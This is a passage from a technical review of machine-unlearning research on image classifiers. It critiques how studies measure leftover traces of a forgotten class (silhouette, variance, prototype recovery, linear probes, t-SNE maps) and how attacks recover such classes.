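Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who can only query the model. The attacker trains a substitute on the model's answers to 20 million queries, then attacks the substitute. On CIFAR-20, the attack's accuracy was 83.00% for fine-tuning, 82.50% for random labelling, 77.50% for influence unlearning and 65.50% for gradient ascent. Because the substitute learned only from the model's outputs, those outputs must contain at least part of the trace, even where simpler output-based attacks did not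 detect it.

### The Tug-of-War score

To compare three measures with one attack accuracy, Xiao and colleagues combine them in a "Tug-of-War" score. They take it from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, who devised it for accuracies. Let $\Delta_f$, $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_t$ be the differences in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on the forget set, the retain set and the test set. The original score is

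$$\mathrm{ToW}=(1-\Delta_f)(1-\Delta_r)(1-\Delta_t).$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a model that matches the retrained one on all three sets scores 1. Because the score is a product, one bad mismatch is enough to lower it. With the CIFAR-20 accuracies, random labelling scores 0.99 and influence unlearning 0.05. But the attacker succeeds slightly more often against random labelling than against influence unlearning, so the accuracy version of the score predicts this kind of leakage poorly.

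Zhao and colleagues call the difference in accuracy "relative", which is open to misreading. *LoReUn* (2025), a later paper that uses the score to evaluate an unlearning method, writes it out as a plain absolute difference. Xiao and colleagues instead divide each difference by the retrained model's value. For any three measures $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$, with $u$ for the unlearned model and $0$ for the retrained one, their version is

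$$\mathrm{ToW}=\prod_{i=1}^{3}\left(1-\frac{|M_i(u)-M_i(0)|}{M_i(0)}\right).$$

They insert overlap, silhouette and variance, and call $1-\mathrm{ToW}$ the misalignment of the representation.

A retrained model has an accuracy of 0 on the forgotten class, so the formula divides by zero for accuracies. Xiao and colleagues report Tug-of-War scores for accuracies, so they must have computed those another way. Plain differences can't have worked for variance, where a gap of 352 would give a factor of −351. The printed formula therefore doesn't fully specify the calculation behind their correlation.

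For a positive measure, the formula gives sensible results when the unlearned model's value is lower than the retrained model's. The factor is then the ratio $M_i(u)/M_i(0)$, so a variance at 30% of the retrained model's gives 0.3. When the unlearned model's value is higher, the factor is $2-M_i(u)/M_i(0)$, which is negative if the value is more than double the retrained model's. For example, if the silhouette is 0.01 for the retrained model and 0.03 for the unlearned one, the difference is trivial but the factor is −1.

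Negative silhouettes are worse. Suppose that the retrained model mixes the forgotten class with other classes and gives it a silhouette of −0.09, while the unlearned model keeps it well apart at 0.62. The factor is

$$1-\frac{0.71}{-0.09}\approx 8.9,$$

although a perfect match would give 1. If the variance and overlap factors are 0.3 and 0.4, the product is 1.07. The misalignment is then −0.07, close to the value for a perfect match, for a model that differs greatly on all three measures. Dividing by the absolute value of the silhouette instead gives a factor of −6.9 and a misalignment of 1.83. The same model would move from one end of the scale to the other because of a sign convention.

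If the class mixes with others, the retrained model's silhouette should be near or below zero, so such values are not unusual. A plain difference would be safer for silhouette and overlap, which have fixed ranges, and the logarithm of the ratio would suit variance.

Even a well-behaved version of the score would lose the direction of each gap. A forgotten class that is far too compact can get the same misalignment as one that is far too scattered, but only the compact class fits the argument based on a surviving cluster.

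### The correlation of 0.88

Across the unlearning methods on CIFAR-20, Xiao and colleagues find a Pearson correlation of 0.88 between misalignment and attack accuracy. They also report that the variance under their own method differs from the retrained model's by less than 3, while the variance under RUM differs by 352. Whether 352 is a large gap depends on the retrained model's variance. If that were 400, RUM's class would have kept an eighth of the retrained model's spread, and if it were 4,000, about nine tenths.

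A correlation of 0.88 is high, but it comes from only eleven models, or twelve with the retrained one. The usual 95% interval is therefore wide, from about 0.6 to 0.97. It should be wider still, because it treats the methods as independent when some are related. SalUn is a version of random labelling, Xiao and colleagues put RUM in the same family, and several other methods share components.

The attack accuracies also fall into two groups, one between 52% and 71% and the other between 84% and 96%. A measure that only separated these groups would already correlate strongly with attack accuracy, even if it couldn't rank the methods within either. The proposed method also has a large influence on the correlation, since it alone accounts for 39% of the variation in attack accuracy among the eleven approximate methods (the squared deviations from their mean). Xiao and colleagues designed it to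 remove these residues and chose its settings partly by attack accuracy, so it was always likely to score low on both the residue measure and attack accuracy.

The correlation might only reflect plain failure to forget. Influence unlearning left 94.95% accuracy on the forgotten class, so the model had hardly forgotten it, and the class's cluster was presumably intact. Accuracy alone is enough to detect that failure, without an embedding measure. Boundary unlearning, at 15.35%, is a milder case. Both methods add points with high attack accuracy and, very likely, high misalignment.

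This can explain only a small part of the result, though. In the table above, the correlation between leftover accuracy and attack accuracy over the eleven methods is just 0.26. Attack accuracy is highest for random labelling and SalUn, which left 0% and 3% accuracy on the forgotten class. On CIFAR-100, influence unlearning did bring accuracy on the forgotten class down to 0.44%, but the attack still reached 89.24%. Recomputing the 0.88 without the two failures would be easy and worthwhile.

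A more basic difficulty is that the embedding measures and the speed of relearning are closely related. The attacker measures how quickly a network can learn to give a group of images one label. If the images' embeddings sit close together and away from all others, a small change to the final layer is enough. Compact, separate groups should therefore be quick to relearn whatever made them compact, and some correlation would appear even if no knowledge remained from training.

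The attacker compares the forgotten class with held-out classes inside one model, while the Tug-of-War score compares the forgotten class across two models. The experiment already includes images from the five held-out classes, and computing variance, silhouette and overlap for them too would bring the measures much closer to the attack. It would also show whether the forgotten class is more compact than an unfamiliar class usually is in that network.

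Finally, a single combined score can't show which measure predicts leakage. For example, overlap might correlate with leakage at 0.9 and variance hardly at all. A separate correlation for each of the three measures would be more useful than one for their product, particularly since the formula can go wrong for the silhouette.

### Measuring on a t-SNE plot

Xiao and colleagues introduce the three measures to quantify their t-SNE plots, and their appendix lists them under the visualisation of "lower-dimensional embeddings". This wording suggests that they computed the measures on the two-dimensional t-SNE coordinates, although they don't say so explicitly. A variance in the hundreds is consistent with either reading, because it is normal on a t-SNE map, which is often a hundred units across, but also possible for embeddings with several hundred dimensions.

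The choice matters most for variance, because of how t-SNE treats distance. As *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017) describes it, the method fits two sets of similarities to each other, one based on a Gaussian curve in the original space and one based on a Student t-distribution on the map. For embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$, the first similarity is

$$p_{j\mid i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\lVert z_i-z_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

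The algorithm sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, which is called the perplexity. Points in dense regions get smaller widths than points in sparse regions.

If the forgotten class shrinks tenfold around its centroid, with all other classes far away, every distance inside it falls tenfold. The algorithm then makes each $\sigma_i$ ten times smaller, so the ratios in the formula stay the same. The map hardly changes, although the true variance has fallen a hundredfold. Variance on a t-SNE map therefore barely reflects the contraction that neural collapse predicts and that intra-class variance is supposed to measure.

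The variance depends mainly on whether the class forms one patch on the t-SNE map or several. If t-SNE splits a class into two equal clumps about 38 units apart, the split alone gives a variance of roughly 352. A gap of the size reported for RUM could mean that the retrained model scatters the class over the map while RUM's model keeps it together. That would be a real difference between the models, but it concerns separation, which silhouette and overlap already cover. The positions of separate clumps also depend on t-SNE's random start, and each model needs its own map.

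*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that silhouette scores computed on a t-SNE map are also unreliable. It proves that the map doesn't always reveal how strongly the original data were clustered. In one example, points at nearly equal distances from each other form two distinct clusters on the map. In another, adding a single maliciously placed point makes data with two clear clusters appear as one shapeless blob. The paper also proves that a t-SNE map can never show one point as extremely far from all the others, whatever the data. A few stray images can dominate a class's variance in the full space, but that effect largely disappears on the map.

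Clusters can also vanish from a t-SNE map without any malicious point. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) presents real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE fails to display. Tuning the settings or optimising better didn't help, because a map with a better value of t-SNE's objective can show the clusters less clearly. This is the dangerous error for unlearning, because a forgotten class that looks well scattered on the map may still be a cluster in the embeddings.

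Random distortion usually weakens a correlation, so the maps must have preserved something relevant to the attack for the correlation to reach 0.88. But if the measures come from the maps, the correlation is only weak evidence that compactness in the network's own embeddings predicts leakage. Computing the same measures on the full embeddings would test this directly.

### Orthogonal unlearning and replay

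Xiao and colleagues blame the leakage on features of the forgotten class that survive in hidden layers far from the output, where random labelling has little effect. Their remedy is a method in two phases. The first, orthogonal unlearning, uses only the forget set. Let $F_l(x;\theta)$ be the output of layer $l$ for image $x$ when the network has weights $\theta$, and let $\theta_{\text{old}}$ be the weights of the original model. Training reduces

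$$L_{\text{orth}}=\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big[F_l(x;\theta)^{\top}F_l(x;\theta_{\text{old}})\big]^2,$$

where $x$ runs over the forget set and $l$ over the first, middle and last blocks of the network. The loss is zero when each new feature vector is at right angles to the old one. (The appendix prints a different loss in its pseudocode, the squared distance between old and new features. That distance is already zero at the start and training would keep it there, so it is presumably a slip.)

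This phase also damages the retained classes, and it stops early if any group of weights changes too much. The second phase, replay, repairs the damage by fine-tuning on the retain set. Its ℓ1 penalty adds the absolute size of the weights to the loss, which pushes weights towards zero unless they help classify the retained classes. On CIFAR-20, both phases together took 78 seconds, compared with 1,801 for retraining. Accuracy on test images was 51.98%, close to the retrained model's 51.31%.

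The method brings the variance close to the retrained model's and the attack's success rate close to that of guessing. This is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated methods, because Xiao and colleagues deliberately changed the embeddings and the leakage fell. But the method also changes other things, and they tested its parts separately.

Keeping the two phases separate mattered most, since running them at once raised attack accuracy to 95.52%. The study also reports that the ℓ1 penalty reduced attack accuracy by 35.07% for class unlearning. If that means percentage points on CIFAR-20, attack accuracy without the penalty would be about 87%, the same as for plain fine-tuning. The penalty also works without an orthogonal phase. Attack accuracy was 63.34% for ℓ1-sparse unlearning, which is fine-tuning with the penalty.

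Orthogonality itself made a smaller difference. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the orthogonal phase with random labelling and kept the replay, attack accuracy rose by only about 3 to 6 points. On CIFAR-20 that would put it below 60%, compared with 95.52% for random labelling alone. Most of the protection therefore came from the replay phase rather than the phase aimed at the forgotten class's embeddings. Replay fine-tunes the network on the retained classes under a penalty that shrinks every unneeded weight.

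## The SalUn ablation: silhouette scores set against recovery tests

Xiao and colleagues multiplied the silhouette score by two other measures, probably computed on t-SNE maps. Habbati and colleagues report the silhouette score alone, computed on the full 512-dimensional embeddings. They also ran two recovery tests on the same models, so we can check whether a class that still forms a cluster can also be recovered.

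### One loss, several choices of weights

The main aim of the study was to find out whether SalUn owes its effect to the weights it selects. For each of ten classes in CIFAR-10 and ten in CIFAR-100, Habbati and colleagues trained an original ResNet-18 and a retrained one. They then unlearned the class from the original model by minimising

$$L=\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\ell(f(x),\tilde y)+\frac{\lambda}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\ell(f(x),y).$$

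Here $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, and $\tilde y$ is a wrong label. $\lambda$ balances forgetting the class against protecting the other classes.

Habbati and colleagues compared SalUn's own selection of half the weights with a random half, a half chosen by squared gradients, and all the weights. Every version of the unlearning ran for ten epochs at the same learning rate, except for one stronger variant described below. Three random seeds gave thirty runs per version on each dataset, but the seeds varied only the unlearning, because each class had a single original model and a single retrained one.

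All these versions brought accuracy on the forgotten class down to 0%, and the choice of weights made no detectable difference to what remained of the class. Habbati and colleagues tested whether the average difference between versions lay within five percentage points, because an ordinary significance test can miss a real difference in noisy data and so can't establish that two methods are equivalent. On CIFAR-10, the difference was within that margin for every pair on both recovery tests. On CIFAR-100, one test was too noisy for most of these comparisons, but on the other the versions differed by less than one percentage point.

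They explain this by where the gradient is concentrated. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient falls in the last two of the network's four blocks and the final classifier. Layer size also matters, because the last block and the classifier hold three quarters of all the weights, so even a random half consists mostly of late weights. SalUn's selection also depends little on the class. The selections for two different classes overlap by 0.397, compared with 0.333 by chance, and a selection made with the retain set overlaps about as much, by 0.395.

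### Prototype recovery and the untrained network

Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, devised prototype recovery as an attack on unlearned models. The attacker passes a few images of the forgotten class through the feature extractor and averages their embeddings into a prototype $p$. A new image with embedding $z$ counts as recovered if $p$ is closer to it than the prototype of any other class. The squared distance is

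$$\lVert z-p\rVert^2=\lVert z\rVert^2-2\,p\cdot z+\lVert p\rVert^2.$$

Since $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, the closest prototype is the one with the highest $2p\cdot z-\lVert p\rVert^2$. The final classifier computes a score of this form, with $2p$ as the weight vector and $-\lVert p\rVert^2$ as the constant. An attacker can therefore restore a class by overwriting one weight vector and one constant, without any training.

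Ha and colleagues used a cosine version of the attack with five images. They blended the new weight vector with the one left by unlearning, in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, and kept only settings that lowered accuracy on the retained classes by at most one percentage point, so that the model's owner would not notice. On CIFAR-10 the attack recovered 95.3% of the forgotten class after SalUn and 58.7% from a retrained model. The gap depends heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$ the attack recovered 97.4% after SalUn and 58.7% from the retrained model, and with $\alpha=0.6$ it recovered 76.2% and 2.2%. Recovery rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the attacks match.

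Habbati and colleagues leave out the blending. They build a centroid from five images of the class, classify other images from that class by the nearest centroid, and average the results over five draws of five images.

Random guessing is too low a baseline for recovery. Habbati and colleagues ran the same attack on a ResNet-18 with random weights and recovered 25.5% of the class on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 22.4% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 1%. An untrained network still preserves colour and coarse texture, which images of one class often share, so its recovery rate is the lower baseline. A retrained model also has features learned from the other classes, so only recovery above the retrained model's level can count as a residue.

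### The results on CIFAR-10

| Model | Silhouette of the forgotten class | Prototype recovery | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 94.3% | not reported |
| SalUn | 0.62 | 93.2% | 98.0% |
| Retrained | −0.09 | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Untrained | not reported | 25.5% | not reported |

After SalUn, the forgotten class is almost as compact and easy to recover as it was before. Of the 93.2% recovery, 25.5 points occur without any training, and the other nine classes account for another 16.0. The remaining 51.7 points may be a residue of training on the forgotten class.

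For every class, recovery and silhouette scores were higher after SalUn than after retraining. The lowest recovery in any SalUn run was 81.0%, for cats, while the highest for a retrained model was 51.8%, for trucks. The lowest silhouette score after SalUn was 0.32, also for cats, and the highest for a retrained model was 0.02, for frogs. Unlike the correlation across methods in the Reminiscence Attack study, this result does not depend on a few extreme cases.

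Habbati and colleagues give silhouettes for all ten classes after SalUn in only one seed. In that seed, the correlation between silhouette and prototype recovery is 0.87, and the classes with the tightest, most separate clusters are the easiest to recover. Across the ten retrained models, the correlation is about zero, and trucks have the lowest silhouette (−0.20) but the highest recovery. Ten classes is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that silhouette can be used to distinguish a surviving cluster from a dissolved one, but not to judge how recoverable a dissolved class is.

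### Why the probe shows a smaller gap

SalUn and retraining differ widely in silhouette score and prototype recovery, but by only 6.2 points on the linear probe. Much of this discrepancy comes from how spread affects each measure.

Habbati and colleagues use cosine distance for the silhouette. For embeddings scaled to length 1, that is half the squared Euclidean distance. The average squared distance from a point $u$ to the $n$ points $u_j$ of a class splits into two parts:

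$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert u-u_j\rVert^2=\lVert u-\bar u\rVert^2+V,$$

where $\bar u$ is the centroid of the class and $V$ its intra-class variance. A point therefore gets a positive silhouette only if its squared distance to its own centroid *plus the variance of its own class* is smaller than the same sum for every other class. (The formula ignores the small correction for leaving the point itself out of its own class.) A nearest-centroid test with exact centroids compares the distances alone. With a centroid from five examples, the expected squared distance grows by $V/5$, so spread still counts, but only a fifth as much.

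Suppose that in a retrained model's embedding space, images of cars have a variance of 0.5, while images of trucks, which the model trained on, have a variance of 0.1. One car image lies at a squared distance of 0.4 from the car centroid and 0.6 from the truck centroid, so a nearest-centroid test classifies it as a car. Its silhouette score is −0.22, since $a=(0.4+0.5)/2=0.45$ and $b=(0.6+0.1)/2=0.35$. If the cars also had a variance of 0.1 and the distances to the centroids stayed the same, the score would be 0.29.

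A linear probe can separate classes that are not compact. It can use a direction in which cars differ slightly but consistently from trucks, even if the cars scatter widely in other directions. Gao and colleagues attribute the high probe scores of retrained models to general features learned from the other classes.

The small gap on the probe is also weak evidence that SalUn matches retraining. The probe missed 2.0% of the forgotten images after SalUn and 8.2% in the retrained model, about four times as many. Habbati and colleagues also report only recall, the share of forgotten images that the probe identifies, which does not fall when the probe wrongly labels retained images as the forgotten class. Gao and colleagues report accuracy on the retained classes as well. In their retrained CIFAR-10 model, this was 94.7% with the model's own classifier and 90.5% with the probe. After SalUn, it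 was 93.2% and 93.1%. In the retrained model, recognising the unfamiliar class therefore came with more errors on the retained classes.

Two problems make the probe results harder to interpret. Habbati and colleagues give no probe result for the untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the retrained model's 91.8% comes from the images and the architecture. The probe's 98.0% after SalUn is also higher than the original model's average accuracy of 94.7% on held-out images of these classes, possibly because the probe test included images from the original training set.

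### Wrong labels that were not random

SalUn and random labelling should give each forgotten image a wrong label drawn at random. Habbati and colleagues recorded the most common wrong prediction for each forgotten class. After SalUn on CIFAR-10, the model classified 83% of airplanes as automobiles, 96% of automobiles as birds, 88% of birds as cats and 84% of cats as deer. Throughout the dataset, the most common wrong prediction was the next class in the list, with trucks, the last class, predicted as airplanes.

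They take the agreement between versions as a sign that the geometry of the embeddings decides where a class goes, but geometry can't easily explain why horses become ships. On CIFAR-100, when all the weights could change, nine of the ten classes also moved to the next class in alphabetical order, so pears became pickup trucks and tanks became telephones. The simplest explanation is that the code gave every image of a class the same wrong label, the next one in the list.

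The way wrong labels are assigned can affect the silhouette score. Random labels pull the images of a class in different directions, whereas with a shared wrong label the network can keep them together and rename the whole group. Some of the compactness after unlearning may therefore come from the labelling. The labelling is unlikely to explain most of it, because Gao and colleagues, who describe their labels as random, also found that images of the forgotten class stayed close to their centroid after SalUn.

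Results from other studies also conflict with the finding that SalUn's weight selection has no effect. Ha and colleagues recovered 95.3% of the class after SalUn and 64.1% after plain random labelling. In a nearest-centroid test, Gao and colleagues got 93.7% and 80.3% respectively. The ablation compares the two methods more cleanly because it held the loss and training schedule fixed, and differences in tuning may explain the other results. If the labels were shared, though, the ablation tested weight selection only for the shared-label variant of the method.

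### The tie on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100 the two recovery tests disagree about SalUn.

| Model | Prototype recovery | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.9% | not reported |
| SalUn | 25.5% | 92.5% |
| SalUn's loss, late layers frozen | 59.0% | 92.2% |
| Retrained | 25.5% | 87.4% |
| Untrained | 22.4% | not reported |

SalUn does as well as retraining on prototype recovery, but the class is still about five points easier to recognise with the probe than it should be. An auditor who ran only the prototype test would therefore pass the model.

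Habbati and colleagues first attribute the tie to the dataset. Many of the hundred classes look alike, so a centroid computed from five images represents any one of them poorly, and even the retrained model scores only three points above the untrained network. But the original model reached 67.9% on the same classes with the same test, so the test can detect a trained class on CIFAR-100, and unlearning caused the drop to 25.5%.

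SalUn and retraining also tie only on average. Recovery of dolphins was 29% after SalUn and 18% after retraining, while for apples it was 50% and 59%. Recovery of a single class varied widely between seeds too. For maple trees, it was 14.5% in one SalUn run and 42.3% in another. Habbati and colleagues found no significant difference between SalUn and retraining here, but that does not show that the two are equivalent.

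The SalUn and retrained models appear to reach the same recovery rate in different ways. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images, and equals 1 if the arrangements match apart from rotation and scale. For forgotten images in the last block on CIFAR-10, average CKA with the original model was about 0.62 after SalUn and 0.12 after retraining. On CIFAR-100, SalUn changed the arrangement more than retraining did, with scores of about 0.42 and 0.52 respectively.

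The shared wrong label may have contributed. Training the network to label pears as pickup trucks should pull the embeddings of pears towards those of pickup trucks, so the nearest centroid would often be the wrong one. Counting which centroids the misclassified images were nearest to would test this.

Low recovery can also result from damage to the whole model. When Ha and colleagues used SalUn to remove ten classes from CIFAR-100 without access to the retain set, prototype recovery fell to 11.7%, far below the retrained model's 44.6%. But the model's accuracy on the retained training images had also fallen, from almost 100% to 23%.

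### Freezing the late layers

Habbati and colleagues tested whether the position of the changed weights matters by running the same unlearning with the last block and the final classifier frozen. Only the earlier layers, which hold 24.8% of the weights, could change. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%.

Because the classifier was frozen, the network could stop predicting the forgotten class only by changing the embeddings of its images. Yet on CIFAR-100 prototype recovery was 59.0%, which is 33.5 points above SalUn and not far below the original model. The images must have moved away from the class's fixed weight vector while staying close enough together for a new centroid to classify them, so a large shift in the embeddings does not prove that a class no longer forms a cluster.

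Freezing the late layers barely changed the probe result, which was 92.2% compared with 92.5% for SalUn. Habbati and colleagues conclude that changing the late layers can give a class the geometry it would have in a retrained model, even though a linear classifier can still separate it from the other classes. An update that, in their words, erases nothing could therefore pass an audit based on geometric scores.

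The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from one geometric score on one dataset. The study reports silhouette scores only for CIFAR-10, and those run against the warning. Versions that could change the late layers left the silhouette between 0.61 and 0.68, while freezing those layers lowered it to 0.56, or 0.53 with a tripled learning rate. All these values are far above the retrained model's −0.09. The differences among them are also small compared with the variation between seeds, since the silhouette for cats after SalUn was 0.51, 0.40 and 0.32 in three runs. In no experiment did a late-layer update lower the silhouette to the retrained level. Measuring silhouettes for the CIFAR-100 models, where prototype recovery did fall to that level, would show whether the warning applies to silhouette scores too.

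"Erases nothing" is also too strong. The retrained model scores 87.4% on the probe even though it never trained on the class, so only the roughly five points by which SalUn exceeds that score are evidence of a residue.

The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights' position, because SalUn changed half of the weights and the frozen version changed only about a quarter. Changing the same number of weights, but only in late layers, would separate the effect of position from that of number. Recovery on CIFAR-100 stayed at 59.4% after tripling the learning rate, which partly addresses the concern that the early layers had changed too little. The higher rate also lowered accuracy on the retained classes by 3 to 6 points.

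### Unequal training and a single reference

Habbati and colleagues trained each original model for 182 epochs but each retrained model for only 40. In the original SalUn study, Fan and colleagues trained their retrained model for 182 epochs. This shorter training could affect every comparison Habbati and colleagues make with a retrained model, because the silhouette measures compactness, and neural collapse, which makes classes more compact, sets in late in training.

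The direction of the error is hard to predict. Longer retraining would probably tighten the retained classes, which, by the formula above, would reduce the average distance from a forgotten image to its nearest other class and lower the silhouette further. But it might also draw the unfamiliar images closer together, which would raise the silhouette. On CIFAR-100, the retrained models classified the retained classes about as well as the unlearned models did, so 40 epochs were enough for comparable accuracy, though not necessarily for equally compact clusters.

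Gao and colleagues provide a useful check because they trained their original and retrained ResNet-18 models with the same settings, for up to 300 epochs with early stopping. Their nearest-centroid test averages the whole class instead of five images. The table compares their results for forgetting one class with those of the ablation.

| Test | SalUn, unequal training | Retrained, unequal training | SalUn, same settings | Retrained, same settings |
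|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nearest centroid | 93.2% | 41.5% | 93.7% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10, linear probe | 98.0% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100, nearest centroid | 25.5% | 25.5% | 85.6% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-100, linear probe | 92.5% | 87.4% | 77.8% | 85.2% |

The wide gap between SalUn and retraining on CIFAR-10 barely changes under equal training, so the number of epochs can't be its main cause. The gap on the probe is even wider than in the ablation. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore the strongest evidence in either study that an unlearned class stays more compact and more recoverable than one the network never learned.

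The CIFAR-100 results conflict on both tests. In the ablation, SalUn ties with retraining on centroids and exceeds it on the probe. In the other study, with the same training settings, SalUn is 15 points above the retrained model on centroids and 7 points below it on the probe. The studies also differ in the number of examples behind each centroid, the forgotten classes (ten in one, five in the other) and the tuning of SalUn, so training length may not explain the conflict. But the claim that late-layer changes hide a surviving class rests on the CIFAR-100 pattern, which did not recur.

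In Gao and colleagues' data, the retrained model scores 85.2% on the CIFAR-100 probe, higher than the original model's 75.0%. The original model may have memorised its training images so well that their embeddings are more tightly clustered than those of test images. A probe fitted to the training images would then assign too small a region to the class. If so, training on a class can lower its probe score, and a score below the retrained model's does not prove forgetting.

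The ablation also has only one retrained model per class. This hardly matters for silhouette and prototype recovery on CIFAR-10, because the ten retrained models, one for each class, all fall far below every SalUn run. It matters more for the five-point excess on the CIFAR-100 probe. Habbati and colleagues report a spread of only 0.1 to 0.2 points for the retrained model's prototype recovery, but that spread comes from repeating the attack on the same networks and leaves out variation between retrainings. Several retrained models per class, like the ten that Yong and colleagues used, would show whether the five-point excess is more than chance.

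Every network in the ablation is a ResNet-18, and a retrained model's recovery rate depends on its architecture. Ha and colleagues recovered 58.7% of a CIFAR-10 class from a retrained ResNet-18, but only 14.0% and 27.1% from two retrained vision transformers, which were also less accurate overall. A 40% recovery rate after unlearning would be below the retrained ResNet-18's rate but well above that of either retrained transformer.

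## Methods whose effect on the embeddings is known

In the attack study and the SalUn ablation, the only evidence of what unlearning had done to the embeddings came from the tests themselves. For a few methods, the design largely determines the effect, so one can work out beforehand what a good measure should show. These methods can therefore be used to check variance, silhouette scores and overlap.

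### Changing only the final classifier

Gao and colleagues explain why neural collapse lets a new final layer remove a class from the outputs. Suppose that ten classes have collapsed completely, so that every embedding equals its class mean $\mu_k$, taken relative to the overall mean. The means have length 1, the inner product of any two is $-1/9$, and each weight vector $w_k$ equals $\mu_k$. Now reverse the forgotten class's weight vector, so that $w_k=-\mu_k$, and leave the other nine as they are:

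- For an image of the forgotten class, the score of that class falls from 1 to −1. The retained classes still score −1/9 each, so the classifier picks one of them.
- For an image of a retained class, the correct class still scores 1. The forgotten class now scores 1/9, which is too low to win.

Accuracy is zero on the forgotten class and perfect on the retained ones, although no embedding has moved.

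Gao and colleagues prove that NegGrad, a common unlearning loss, leads to much the same solution. NegGrad combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. If the class means have collapsed and stay fixed, the best weight vector for the forgotten class points directly away from that class's mean. Each retained class's weight vector gains a component in the direction of that mean, which raises the retained class's score on forgotten images.

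They then ran seven unlearning methods on the final layer alone. When removing one class of CIFAR-10, every method left at most 0.01% accuracy on that class. Accuracy on the retained classes was between 93.1% and 94.5%, compared with 94.0% in the original model. Plain fine-tuning removed the class more effectively this way than when it could change all the weights, which left 47.7% accuracy on the forgotten class. The main exception was a projection-based method, which failed when it had to remove several classes at once.

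A new final layer does not require training. *OPC* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2025) calculated one by least squares, with a target of zero for every forgotten image and the correct label for every retained image. After three CIFAR-10 classes were removed this way, accuracy on test images of those classes was 0.4%, while accuracy on the retained classes rose from 94.4% to 95.3%.

Methods that change only the final layer leave the feature extractor as it was, so variance, silhouette and overlap keep exactly the values they had in the original model. In the SalUn ablation, replacing only the final layer would leave the forgotten class's silhouette at 0.66, compared with −0.09 in the retrained models. Both the silhouette and a linear probe would correctly detect a residue. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, deleted the output for the digit 3 from a small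 digit recogniser and found that every probe still gave its original value. *FG-OrIU* (2026) likewise reports effortless recovery after setting the forgotten classes' weights to zero.

Methods that can change the whole network can behave similarly. When Gao and colleagues used random labelling to unlearn the airplane class in CIFAR-10, output accuracy on airplanes fell to nearly zero within the first few training steps. Linear-probe and nearest-centroid accuracy hardly changed throughout.

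Their remedy is to stop the final layer from moving independently. At the start of each epoch, they set every class's weight vector to the centred mean of its embeddings, scaled to length 1, and freeze it while the feature extractor trains. Because the forgotten class's vector always points at the class, the network can stop predicting the class only by changing the embeddings. The table shows the results for one forgotten class of CIFAR-10. UNSIR trains the network on noise designed to damage the class, then repairs the network on the retain set.

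| Method | Probe, ordinary classifier | Probe, class-mean classifier | Output accuracy on the forgotten class, class-mean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 92.5% | 85.7% | 80.7% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 84.7% | 78.1% |
| UNSIR | 85.3% | 31.2% | 12.9% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 60.7% | 33.8% |
| NegGrad with retain training | 67.1% | 68.0% | 54.5% |
| Retrained model | 77.4% | not applicable | not applicable |

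In Gao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, the remedy does not bring the probe below the retrained model's score for random labelling or SalUn, although they write that it consistently does. Both models also still classify about four in five images from the forgotten class correctly, so they have barely forgotten it. At least this failure is visible in the outputs, which it was not with the ordinary classifier. The remedy worked best with UNSIR, but there the probe fell 46 points below the retrained model's score, a gap large enough to show that the unlearned model differs from a retrained one.

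With an ordinary classifier, SCRUB and NegGrad already had lower probe scores than the retrained model, so it is too strong to say that unlearning methods in general only disconnect the classifier and leave the embeddings intact.

### Distorting the embeddings linearly

An unlearning method may also change every embedding, but in a way that a linear map can reverse. Jung and colleagues test for this with feature-mapping recovery. Let $f_0(x)$ be the original model's embedding of image $x$ and $f_u(x)$ the unlearned model's. They find the matrix that best maps one back to the other,

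$$W^*=\arg\min_W\sum_x\lVert f_0(x)-W f_u(x)\rVert^2,$$

and pass $W^*f_u(x)$ to the original model's final layer. The calculation takes about six seconds. It needs the original model, so it suits an auditor better than an outside attacker.

In a revised version of *One-Point Contraction*, the map restored accuracy on the forgotten classes to within 5–15% of the original model's across 14 methods. The first version gives detailed results for forgetting three CIFAR-10 classes. The original model was 94.8% accurate on test images of those classes, and the map restored accuracy to between 81.7% (after gradient ascent) and 94.5% (after a form of boundary unlearning).

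The revised version describes the calibration as having no access to the forgotten data, but in the first version the calibration images come from a validation set that must include other images of the forgotten classes. Jung and colleagues also used that set to fit a new final layer from labels, and the layer could not have learned to predict a class without examples of it.

The recovery results don't establish their conclusion that current methods apply "an invertible linear distortion" to the embeddings. The map also recovered 70.4% from the retrained model, which started from random weights, so its embeddings are not a distorted copy of the original model's. Recovery from the unlearned models was 11 to 24 points higher. A linear map can restore accuracy whenever the features separate the classes well enough, even if it reproduces the original embeddings poorly. Reporting how closely the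 mapped embeddings match the originals would test whether the distortion is linear and invertible.

Still, the possibility of a linear distortion exposes a weakness in the measures. Suppose the forgotten class has embeddings at $(0,y)$ and a retained class has embeddings at $(100,y)$, with $y=-1,0,1$ in both. Multiplying the first coordinate of every point by 0.001 moves the retained class to $(0.1,y)$.

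| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-class variance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Variance divided by total variance | 0.0003 | 0.996 |
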